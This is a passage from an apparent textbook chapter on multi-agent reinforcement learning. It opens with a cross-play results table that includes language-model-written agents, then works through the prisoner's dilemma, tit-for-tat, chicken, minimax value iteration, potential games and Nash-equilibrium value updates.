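|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
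| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Agents trained with high entropy agree with each other almost perfectly, yet they score only 4.41 with the bot that follows human conventions. So high cross-play scores between runs are necessary for working with strangers, but far from sufficient. The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play while imitating a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote after reading a description of the conventions. It scores higher with the convention bot than the bot does with itself (21.05).

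Language models may succeed partly because shared training data gives separate runs the same conventions. Memorised solutions probably don't explain all of their success. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, but its programs did better in cross-play there than the older methods, and the models' programs also cooperated in two new kitchens.

### When the agents want different things

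The prisoner's dilemma shows what changes when each agent has its own reward. Each cell gives agent 1's reward first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A planner can still maximise the sum of the rewards. The sum is a single number, so everything about $\Gamma(M)$ applies to it, and the planner tells both agents to cooperate for a total of 6. But if agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 can earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting, and if agent 2 defects, agent 1 can earn 1 instead of 0 by defecting too. The same is true of agent 2, so without enforcement both defect and earn 1 each. The policy with the largest sum is therefore not an equilibrium here, although the best joint policy always is when the agents share a reward.

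The planner can fix this by changing the rewards. If the agents pool their rewards and split them equally, an agent whose teammate cooperates gets 3 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting. If the teammate defects, the agent gets 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The agents then share one objective again, and the problem is an MMDP.

Repeating the game can also make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose agent 2 plays tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies agent 1's previous action. Agent 1 then faces an MDP with two states, one for each action agent 2 could take next. With $\gamma=0.9$, cooperating forever gives a discounted return of 30, while alternating between defecting and cooperating gives 26.3. With $\gamma=0.6$, alternating is better, at 7.81 against 7.5. Cooperating forever is optimal when $\gamma$ is at least 2/3. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, though,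 because if both agents always defect, neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

The order of choices can matter too. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If they choose in turn and each maximises its own reward, the first goes straight and the second swerves, since 2 is better than 0. Whoever chooses first therefore gets 7, whereas in a team with a shared reward the order doesn't change the optimum.

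### Which rewards still allow a single-agent method

If two agents have exactly opposed rewards, we can keep value iteration and replace the maximum with a minimax:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[r(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma V(s')\Big].$$

Agent 1 chooses its action probabilities to maximise its reward against the worst that agent 2 can do. If no entry in a payoff table changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the table's minimax value changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Each update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, just as for a single agent, and the values converge to what agent 1 can guarantee itself. The agents must still choose simultaneously, so they may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

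A second favourable case is a potential game. It has a function $\Phi$ of the joint action such that, when one agent alone changes its action, that agent's reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. We can maximise $\Phi$ as if it were a shared reward. At the maximum, no agent can raise $\Phi$ alone, so none can raise its own reward alone either, and the joint action is an equilibrium. With several states, the same condition must hold for an agent's long-run reward when it alone changes its whole policy.

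The equilibrium may be bad for everyone. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game with $\Phi=0$ if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do, so maximising $\Phi$ leads to mutual defection. A planner therefore has to choose between maximising the total payoff and finding a plan that selfish agents will follow.

For arbitrary rewards, the agents could replace the maximum at each state with their rewards in a Nash equilibrium. A state may have several equilibria with different rewards, so they would need to agree on a rule for choosing one. Even then, the updates may not converge, because a tiny change in the payoffs can cause a large change in the equilibrium. Suppose the reward for defecting against a cooperator is 2.99 instead of 5, and the agents always pick the best equilibrium. They cooperate and earn 3 each. If that reward rises to 3.01, mutual defection becomes the only equilibrium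 and they earn 1 each, whereas a maximum would change by at most 0.02.

Better estimates of the action values can't solve the problem either. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2005 proof that two games can have identical action values but different equilibria, even when each game has only one stationary equilibrium. Any rule that computes a policy from action values alone gives the same policy for both games, so it must be wrong for at least one.
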